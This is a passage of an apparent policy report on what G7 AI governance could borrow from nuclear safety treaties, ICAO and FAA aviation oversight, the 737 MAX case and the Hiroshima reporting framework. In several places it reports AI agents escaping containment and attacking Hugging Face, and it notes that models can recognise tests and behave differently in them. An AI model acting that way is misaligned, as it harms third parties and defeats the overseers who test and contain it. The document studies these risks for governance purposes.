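This was a case of neighbours paying a host state to reduce a danger they shared. It suggests that money can buy repairs fairly quickly, but that persuading a state to shut down something valuable takes a larger incentive. For Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, that incentive was EU membership, which the G7 could not have offered.

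### Peer review without penalties

The 1986 treaties dealt with what happens after an accident. Governments took until June 1994 to adopt one on prevention, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and they limited it to civil power plants on land. Each party must have a nuclear safety law, a regulator, enough money and trained staff for its plants, and emergency plans. Article 6 requires a state to upgrade an unsafe plant or plan to shut it down "as soon as practically possible". The state may consider its energy needs and economy when setting the date, so a government with few alternatives can justify a long delay.

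The convention relies on peer review. Every three years each government reports on how it has met its obligations. The other parties send written questions, and officials defend the report at a meeting in Vienna. The convention sets no penalty for poor performance. The drafters called it an "incentive convention", meaning that it depends on the parties' shared interest in safety. In practice it also depends on their wish to avoid embarrassment in front of other experts.

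The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's joint volume argues that this achieved more than some observers expected. About three times as many delegates attended the second meeting in 2002 as the first in 1999, and many states began to publish their reports along with the questions and answers. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. But attendance and openness are only indirect signs of safety, and three IAEA lawyers wrote the chapter that makes this argument.

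The 2005 meeting concluded that every party present was complying. Six years later, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, one of those parties. Peer review starts from what a government reports about itself, so reviewers have trouble finding a danger the government has not recognised.

### Controlling material and equipment

Attempts to control nuclear weapons were more ambitious from the start. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

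The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, first banning and destroying the bombs and then setting up controls. It could not accept inspectors on its territory and the loss of its veto while the United States still had the bomb. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it.

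Historians still disagree about what was most to blame for the failure of the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In two of them, Zaidi and Dafoe point to the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

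Altman's proposal for a forum under American leadership could meet the same objection, because countries that are behind may see it as a way to keep them behind. G7 allies would object less strongly than Moscow did, but they too would want to know what they get in return.

Export control began on a smaller scale. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven supplier states began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. All of them except the Soviet Union, the others' main enemy at the time, are now in the G7.

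The suppliers drew up a list of nuclear materials and equipment that they would export only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives, accepted IAEA safeguards on them and protected them from theft. The guidelines became public in 1978. Each government applies them through its own export law rather than under a treaty. That made it easier to include France, which stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

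The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped suppliers from undercutting one another on safeguards, but its controls had large gaps. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme partly with industrial equipment that was not on the group's control list, and the group extended its controls the following year. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

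### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics of the analogy first object that nuclear material is easier to track than model parameters. A state cannot make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and radioactive and can be weighed. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short, whereas copying a model's parameters leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

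AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases its argument on this difference. It describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, because a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate their supply. But smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, also thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

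Some studies in Hatz's review are more optimistic about chips. One argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that arms control has handled before if they focused on hardware. This idea matters most for verifying a slowdown. Another study concedes that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing a model's parameters has no close nuclear parallel.

Control over the technology also differs, because governments built the first bombs, while companies build frontier models and decide when to release them. Gibbons compares their chief executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and worries about one person having so much power in either case. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, add that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments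 can respond. The contrast is weaker for power stations. A private utility ran Three Mile Island, and the notification convention expressly covers accidents at facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction.

Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear weapons. Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb would do, whereas David Sacks can still call the fear of AI a panic. Reactors also change slowly enough for a review every three years, but AI developers may replace their best model several times in that period.

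These objections weaken the case for AI safeguards or export controls much more than the case for a safety regime, because governments can warn one another and compare their regulators whether or not the technology has a scarce ingredient. AI Frontiers itself prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which have much in common with the safety side of the IAEA. Much of the disagreement over "an IAEA for AI" is therefore about whether people mean the agency's safeguards work or its safety work.

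Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that the nuclear record can supply concepts, show which policies are likely to fail and make bold proposals easier to discuss, even where nobody should copy its institutions. That is a fair defence of studying the history, but it does little to help a G7 government choose what to adopt.

### What could carry over

A duty to notify other governments of accidents looks like the best rule to borrow from nuclear safety. Governments would give up little, and the duty can accommodate confidential information and apply to private companies. But Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl while Moscow kept quiet, and an AI system that escapes its operators' control inside a data centre produces no fallout for other countries to detect. Other governments might find out only if the system attacked someone who noticed. The home government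 may not know either, so an agreement between states would need national laws that require developers to report to their own authorities.

The trigger would also need to be broader than the one in the 1986 treaty. Under a similar clause for AI, the US government would have had to decide in July whether the attack on Hugging Face could seriously affect another country, and it could have concluded that the attack could not. A treaty that covers only cross-border damage also leaves out near misses, and warnings about those might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. The older reporting system for reactor incidents, which passes on lessons from operating experience, is a better model for this part of any AI incident channel.

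Peer review is harder to transfer to AI because few G7 members have a leading AI developer. In 1994, six of the seven ran nuclear power plants and could send engineers who knew the work. But the nuclear reviews assess how well each government supervises its industry, and officials can judge that for AI without having built a frontier model. Canadian or Italian officials could reasonably ask whether the American authorities have access to models that companies use only internally. Annual reviews would suit AI better than the three-year cycle used for nuclear safety.

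G7 aid for AI safety would have to go to different recipients than aid for nuclear safety did. The dangerous reactors of 1992 belonged to poor states, while the riskiest AI models belong to some of the richest companies in the world, which can pay for their own precautions. G7 money would do more good if it went to the likely victims, for instance by helping hospitals and small countries fix vulnerable software before a new model makes the flaws easier to exploit.

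Supplier rules fit chips better than models, because a government can stop a shipment but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Even for chips, the G7 is too narrow a group to act alone. Of the four places that dominate chip supply, only Japan and the United States are members, though the Netherlands is linked to the group through the European Union. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group brought in the Soviet Union because a big supplier outside the group could have undercut its rules.

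### Whether agreement needed an accident

Negotiators worked on an emergency assistance treaty in the 1960s but gave up. The Three Mile Island accident revived the idea and led to guidelines. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties within five months. This history could suggest that governments bind themselves only after a disaster.

Not all nuclear cooperation followed an accident. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an agreement with the IAEA on mutual help in radiation emergencies in 1963, long before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so a small group of friendly neighbours could reach such an agreement without a catastrophe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began work on incident reporting in 1978, a year before Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed a deliberate act, India's 1974 nuclear test.

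Disasters did not always lead to new treaties. After Fukushima, the legal part of the IAEA's action plan focused mainly on carrying out existing treaties and strengthening liability. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set stricter goals for new plants and for upgrading old ones. The United States and others resisted, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

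Unlike the other two accidents, Chernobyl sent dangerous fallout over other countries, embarrassed a government that was starting to open up, and happened when drafts were ready. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each factor contributed, but the drafts are the only one governments can prepare in advance.

So far, the Hugging Face attack looks more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. It was alarming but did little lasting damage, and the G7's response has been similar to that of 1979, with statements and voluntary measures. Officials could still use the time as their predecessors did, by writing down which AI incidents should be reported, to whom and how quickly. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 were not binding, but negotiators were able to build on them in 1986.

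## Aviation safety as a precedent

In aviation, a country can penalize another for regulating badly, even though there is no world regulator. If American inspectors find that another country does not supervise its airlines properly, those airlines cannot add flights to the United States until their government fixes the problem. The Convention on Nuclear Safety sets no such penalty.

People who cite aviation as a model for AI want to copy different parts of it. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes certifying frontier models before use, through testing and audits like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The tests would cover cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Amodei adds that the strongest models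 may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

Others focus more on what happens after something goes wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, reports Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU's system for reporting AI incidents should copy two aviation principles: keep reporting separate from liability, and have an independent authority run investigations. Hatz also notes work on aviation's handling of near misses as a model for AI. A group led by Robert Trager wants to apply the penalty described above to AI.

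### From the treaty to the certificate

The aviation safety system rests on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The convention divides the work between ICAO and national governments (FCDO, 1953).

ICAO's governing Council adopts the standards, which cover subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. Each needs a two-thirds vote, so a single government cannot block a standard as it can block a sentence in a G7 text. A government that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO, which tells all the other members (Article 38).

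National authorities certify aircraft in two steps. The manufacturer's home regulator normally issues a type certificate, which approves the design after years of analysis and test flights. Each aircraft then needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country where it is registered. Under Article 33, other countries must recognise this second certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft registered in Japan can therefore land in Canada without Canadian engineers examining it first.

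Bilateral agreements cover how Japan accepts foreign aircraft designs for its own airlines, which Article 33 does not oblige it to do. Under these agreements, a regulator "validates" the type certificate from the manufacturer's country, usually by checking selected parts of the work instead of repeating all of it.

### How market access enforces the standards

ICAO can inspect countries' aviation oversight systems, but it cannot punish anyone. It says it is not a regulator and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down routes. ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution* says mandatory audits began in January 1999 because of widespread concern about weak national regulators. ICAO reports that by January 2025 its auditors had covered 187 member states, 97% of the total. None of the findings were public until 2006, and releasing audit summaries became mandatory only in March 2008 (Flight Safety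 Foundation, 2007).

Governments impose the penalty for weak safety oversight. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how American inspectors assess foreign governments, rather than individual airlines, on eight elements of oversight, including adequate laws, trained staff, regular surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. A country that fails goes into Category 2. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer watch but may not expand them. Airlines that do not yet fly there may not start unless they hire aircraft and crews from an approved carrier.

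The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, and American airlines took market share from Mexican ones, as Reuters journalist David Shepardson reported. Mexico overhauled its civil aviation law and received help from FAA experts. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) announced the restored rating that September, more than two years after the downgrade.

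The FAA decides who may fly to American airports, but it has no authority over Mexican officials. Mexican airlines want to fly there, which puts pressure on their government. ICAO's standards matter because Mexico had already accepted them, and the FAA can use them to judge Mexico's oversight. The European Union and China have related policies, so a country with poor oversight risks losing access to several of the largest markets at once.

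This pressure works best on countries that need the American market more than the United States needs theirs. In April 2025, the Category 2 countries in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) included Bangladesh and a group of small Caribbean states.

### What the accident figures can show

Flying has become much safer under this system. MIT News' *Study* gives the risk of death as 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, which makes a boarding about 39 times safer. The most recent years look less tidy in the figures from ICAO's safety reports:

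| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

The 2025 figures come from ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, and those for the two earlier years come from an August 2025 ICAO release. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose because a single Air India crash killed 260 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes. Fatal accidents are so rare that one year's figures are weak evidence of a trend. Over a longer period, the airlines' trade association, IATA, counts one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*.

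It is hard to say how much of this is due to the international rules. Arnold Barnett, who calculated the long-run figures at MIT, credits better technology (such as collision-warning systems), extensive training and the work of regulators. Engines and navigation would surely have improved without the Chicago Convention.

In 2018–22 the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the worst of Barnett's three groups of countries than in the best, although ICAO's standards apply to nearly all of these countries. Some of that gap must come from poverty, older equipment and difficult airports. But ICAO's auditors also give national oversight systems an average score of 69%, and find the worst weaknesses in fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. Common standards evidently do little for countries that lack the people to apply them.

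### Investigations and near misses

Article 26 of the Chicago Convention requires a country where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry. The country of registration may send observers and must be given the findings. Under ICAO's detailed rules, the purpose of the inquiry is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

An independent authority runs the investigation of an aircraft crash, and the manufacturer contributes expertise. OpenAI, by contrast, set the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

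The American system for reporting near misses grew out of a failure to pass on a warning. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

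Incident reporting seems to conflict with using liability to keep AI developers careful, because a company that expects its reports to be used against it in court will write fewer of them. American aviation law has a workable compromise. Courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence.

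### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of a jet that first flew in 1967. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using, and they landed safely. Their written report left out much of what happened. The next day the same aircraft, flown by a different crew, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after MCAS again acted on false readings, killing 157 people and bringing the total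 to 346.

The FAA had approved the MAX in 2017. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the MAX, including on MCAS. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across groups that were not in contact with one another. In a later settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

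Regulators elsewhere had validated the American approval without examining MCAS closely themselves. They were relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing.

After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, other regulators stopped waiting for it:

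| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China and Indonesia ground the MAX; the FAA tells other regulators that it is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and then the EU's regulator, EASA, suspend flights |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada acts, followed within hours by the United States |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA clears the modified aircraft |
| January 2021 | Canada, the EU and Britain clear it |
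| December 2021 | China approves the modifications |

The FAA said in its defence that other regulators had acted without data, and that it grounded the aircraft once satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. Waiting for data is reasonable, since grounding a fleet is expensive and early guesses about a crash are often wrong. But the FAA knew the most about the aircraft and was among the last regulators to act, and Ethiopia chose to send the flight recorders to France for analysis instead of the United States.

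EASA then declined to rely on the FAA's clearance. Its engineers reviewed the whole flight control system, not only MCAS, and its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. It let the MAX return ten weeks after the FAA did and set some conditions of its own, including one that allowed crews to silence the kind of false stall warning that had distracted the pilots in both crashes.

The problem was that foreign regulators could not see how much of the checking the home regulator had handed to the company. Having every country certify everything for itself would be the wrong remedy, because it would be very expensive and most countries lack the engineers. Instead, any G7 agreement to accept one another's AI tests should require each government to disclose who ran the test, what access they had and who paid them. It should also preserve each country's right to test again. Some recognition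 schemes forbid this. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical goods, does not let countries repeat one another's tests, so that nobody can use them to obstruct trade.

EASA could check the FAA's work because it certifies Airbus aircraft and so employs people who know how to assess an airliner. Few G7 governments have comparable expertise in frontier AI, although Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models.

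### Certifying a model like an aircraft

To certify a large airliner, regulators require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. If the world's 38 million airline flights a year average two and a half hours, they total 95 million hours, so a fault that occurred once in a billion flight hours on every aircraft would cause about one crash a decade.

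Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. There is no agreed unit of exposure to replace the flight hour, and no agreed limit on how often a model may help someone build a weapon or evade its operators' controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework for federal regulation specifies how it would override state laws in far more detail than it specifies the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest depends. Unlike wings, models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

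Even a precise pass mark depends on assumptions. In its safety analysis of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false command within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Tests of whether a model is dangerous rely on similar assumptions about what users and attackers will do.

The pace of AI development is an equally serious problem. The FAA approved the MAX about five years after Boeing applied. The Chicago Convention also exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if its maker submits the prototype within three years of the standard's adoption. Amodei points out that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Developers update their models every few months, so a certificate for one version may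 be little evidence that the next is safe. Regulators could certify the developer's testing process and then check only the significant changes, as they do for modified aircraft. But the MAX was also a modified aircraft, and the change that made it dangerous looked minor on paper.

Governments can still act before they have a perfect test. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, decades before engineers settled on the billion-hour figure, and engineers learned what to measure from the accidents in between. *Beyond Training* makes the related point that aviation tolerates some failures but invests heavily in learning from each one. The paper finds aviation most useful as a guide to incident reporting, which seems right because investigators can explain a failure without first agreeing on an acceptable failure rate.

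Proposals also differ on who should do the certifying. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator under White House control and argues for independent standard-setting and auditing built on companies' existing safety systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might settle on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US stockbrokers, which is also the model Demis Hassabis prefers. Independence from the White House would protect developers from political favouritism, but after the MAX, independence from the developers matters just as much, and an industry-funded body would find that harder to demonstrate.

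Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted, as soon as Amodei published the plan, that it would draw charges of regulatory capture. Aviation also gives those charges some support, since Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. But the cost of developing an airliner is probably a bigger reason for their dominance than the cost of certifying it.

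### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of these problems by using ICAO's audits as its model instead of the FAA's approval of designs. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Governments would agree on minimum standards, national regulators would apply them to companies, and the organisation would check whether each country had the necessary laws and could enforce them.

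In one version of the standards, each country would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the firms that train them, and large data centres. The paper's example thresholds are 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. The model threshold is a tenth of the one in the draft American bill. David Sacks has questioned that higher figure as out of date, so the organisation would have to keep revising its own. Because developers would have to submit information before training a model, the scheme could cover a prototype that a company never meant to release.

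The penalty would again be loss of market access. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Governments normally have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this rule the punishment would be automatic unless they acted to stop it. The weakness is that if one large market left, others might follow.

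The proposal takes some features from outside aviation. Like the Financial Action Task Force, the new organisation would check whether a country has rules and whether they work in practice. It could also monitor companies directly for small states that asked it to. As at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the most advanced countries might have reserved seats on the board.

Trager and colleagues concede two differences from aviation. Software is harder to stop at a border than a physical product. The great powers also have similar interests in safe flights, whereas in AI some might use inspections to learn what their rivals' best companies can do. Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces this risk, but other countries must then rely on the home regulator, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

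The plan also assumes enough agreement on minimum standards, which is still missing three years later. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions cover the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea define the models they regulate by a numerical threshold on a property of the model itself.

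The paper allows for a small group of countries to start and let others join, and the G7 could be that group. But in aviation the United States mostly uses access to its market to discipline countries with weaker regulators, whereas in frontier AI the oversight that matters most is American. Italy or Japan would therefore have to be willing to turn away American models if US regulation fell short. Europe could ground the 737 MAX for ten weeks longer than the United States did because its airlines had other aircraft. European companies would find the best American models harder to replace, and the US government can also withhold those models.

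Audits without the trade penalty would be easier to start. Most of the eight elements the FAA assesses concern the regulator rather than the aircraft: whether it has legal powers, qualified staff and regular inspections, and whether it follows up on what it finds. G7 governments could assess one another's supervision of AI in a similar way, and publish the results, before agreeing on what score a model needs to pass.

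## Voluntary commitments and company reporting

Companies write their own reports to the Hiroshima AI Process, and nobody inspects the practices they describe. The process relies on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce. In November 2026, France gathered further promises from governments and companies in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

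### Principles, a code and a questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly and few countries had rules for it. By December their digital ministers had adopted two main texts, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. The twelve principles apply to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how international AI agreements treat gender, mentions reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting personal data among them. The code of conduct is for developers only. Its eleven recommended actions repeat the first eleven principles in more detail.

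Under the code, developers should test a model before and after release, publish its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect its parameters from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Its list of dangers is longer than the one the digital ministers adopted in May 2026, and includes nuclear threats and models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 had therefore described something close to loss of control more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

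The code included no way to check whether anyone followed it. In March 2024, in Trento, Italy, the ministers promised to develop one. They turned to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, according to the main independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most of the questions that matter for frontier models are in the first four sections, on finding risks, managing them, informing users and running the company. They include how a company classifies risks and how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development. The other three sections deal with labelling AI content, safety research and benefits to society.

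OECD staff check that the reporting organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. In return, the OECD displays its name and logo, with a warning that this neither endorses the organisation nor certifies that it complies with the code.

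The only penalty is removal from the OECD's listing, which the OECD may impose if a company goes more than a year without reporting or its conduct turns out not to match its report. OECD staff do not look for mismatches, so someone else, most likely a journalist or an employee, would have to find one first.

### Two answers to one question

The opening question is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic filed their first answers on 15 April 2025.

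OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes at length how the company assesses and manages risk. OpenAI rates a model's capabilities in several areas of risk. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The company also classifies risks as acceptable, requiring mitigation or unacceptable, based on their likelihood and impact. It lists eight areas that get particular attention, including help with biological attacks and weak human oversight.

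Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, and it answers most of the other questions the same way.

Anthropic's hub may well contain as much detail as OpenAI's longer answer, so the difference in length does not show that OpenAI manages risk better. But Anthropic can rewrite the hub at any time, so a reader who follows the link a year later may not see what the company was reporting in April 2025. OpenAI's answer is not much easier to check, because it refers to "defined risk thresholds" without stating them.

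OpenAI was also asked when it tests models in secure environments. It described access restricted to authorised users, audit logs and security monitoring, which are mainly measures for keeping people out. It did not explain how it would contain a model, though the question did not specifically ask. Fifteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The report can be honest even if there was a serious gap in containment, because it describes a procedure and gives no evidence of how well it works.

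### What the reviewers found

The OECD's own review of the first 20 reports was fairly positive. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The larger technology firms were generally further ahead, and OECD (2025) singles out their work on society-wide risks. Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and had got their technical, legal and executive teams talking to one another. This benefit does not depend on outsiders reading the reports. The findings about risk management are weaker evidence, because the reviewers relied on the companies' own descriptions.

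Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the scheme or might use it. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on its models, so a reader comparing two reports is often looking at different kinds of information.

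Most answers were too general to verify. Companies rarely separated what they already did from what they planned to do, and they described safety tests but seldom gave results such as error rates. This was partly because many questions asked whether a company did something, not how. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and pointed to documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to answer fully.

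The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has separate routes for companies that develop models, build applications on them or only use them, and it takes account of AI agents. This should reduce irrelevant answers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, calls the new version an improvement but finds a basic gap, because a company could still describe its risk management process without naming a single risk it faces or any measure it takes in response.

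The study proposes requiring developers to link each risk to the measures against it, drawn from an agreed list. A catalogue of 72 practices from NIST, the American standards agency, could serve as that list. A developer might then have to enter "agents leave the test environment" as a risk and network isolation as the measure against it. Bogen and colleagues would also require the entry to state who audited the measure, when, and with what result. A government could act on such an entry, for instance by asking to see the audit.

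More demanding questions might drive companies away. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. Small firms also have few people to spare for paperwork. But the G7 could ask much more of the handful of frontier developers and leave the short form for everyone else.

### Who reports and who does not

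Nineteen organisations reported in April 2025, and the first round eventually included 25. The OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026, and its list shows four more in November.

Few of the 31 organisations have anything to do with frontier models. The 31 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, but also RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Nine are French, up from none in the first round, which suggests that a country holding the G7 presidency can recruit domestic organisations when it tries. Japan supplied seven, the same number as in April 2025, as 春夏冬 points out. None of the 31 is based in Britain or Italy.

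Meta and xAI, two American developers of frontier models, have not reported in either round. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, pledged in May 2026 to complete the new questionnaire but had not done so by the end of November. Amazon and SoftBank, which had reported under the first version, made the same pledge and had not completed the new questionnaire either. More than 50 organisations made the pledge, and fewer than half had reported six months later. The others can still report, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list of pledges.

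Companies face almost no penalty for not filling in the questionnaire. Even among the 17 organisations that helped design it, fewer than half had done so by late 2025. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when buying or funding AI. This would give companies a reason to take part without a new law, but also a reason to make their reports flattering, so it would work better if someone checked the reports.

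The number of governments supporting the process has grown faster than the number of companies. By August 2026, 69 countries and the European Union had joined the Friends Group, which is for countries that support the process's aims. Supporting the process does not oblige a country to make its companies report.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, and about 50 people joined by video. Both governments and companies signed the Call, unlike the Hiroshima code, which governments wrote for companies. In some clauses the signatories promise to do something, while in others they only "recognize" that something matters. The table is based on the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

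| Subject | Who is promising | Wording | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers, developers | "committed to establishing" | Deadline, and who writes it |
| Publication of test results | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Which results are too sensitive |
| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | What the standards are |
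| Capabilities, limits and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | When, and to whom |
| Independent evaluation of models | Developers | commit to support it "where appropriate" | Who decides what is appropriate |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | When to use them |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Any action |
| Monitoring and protection of internal researchers | Developers | "recognize the importance" | Any specific duty |
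| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" for clear law | Any change in the law |
| Stronger incident reporting | All signatories | "recognize the value" | What to report, to whom and how fast |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Who runs them |

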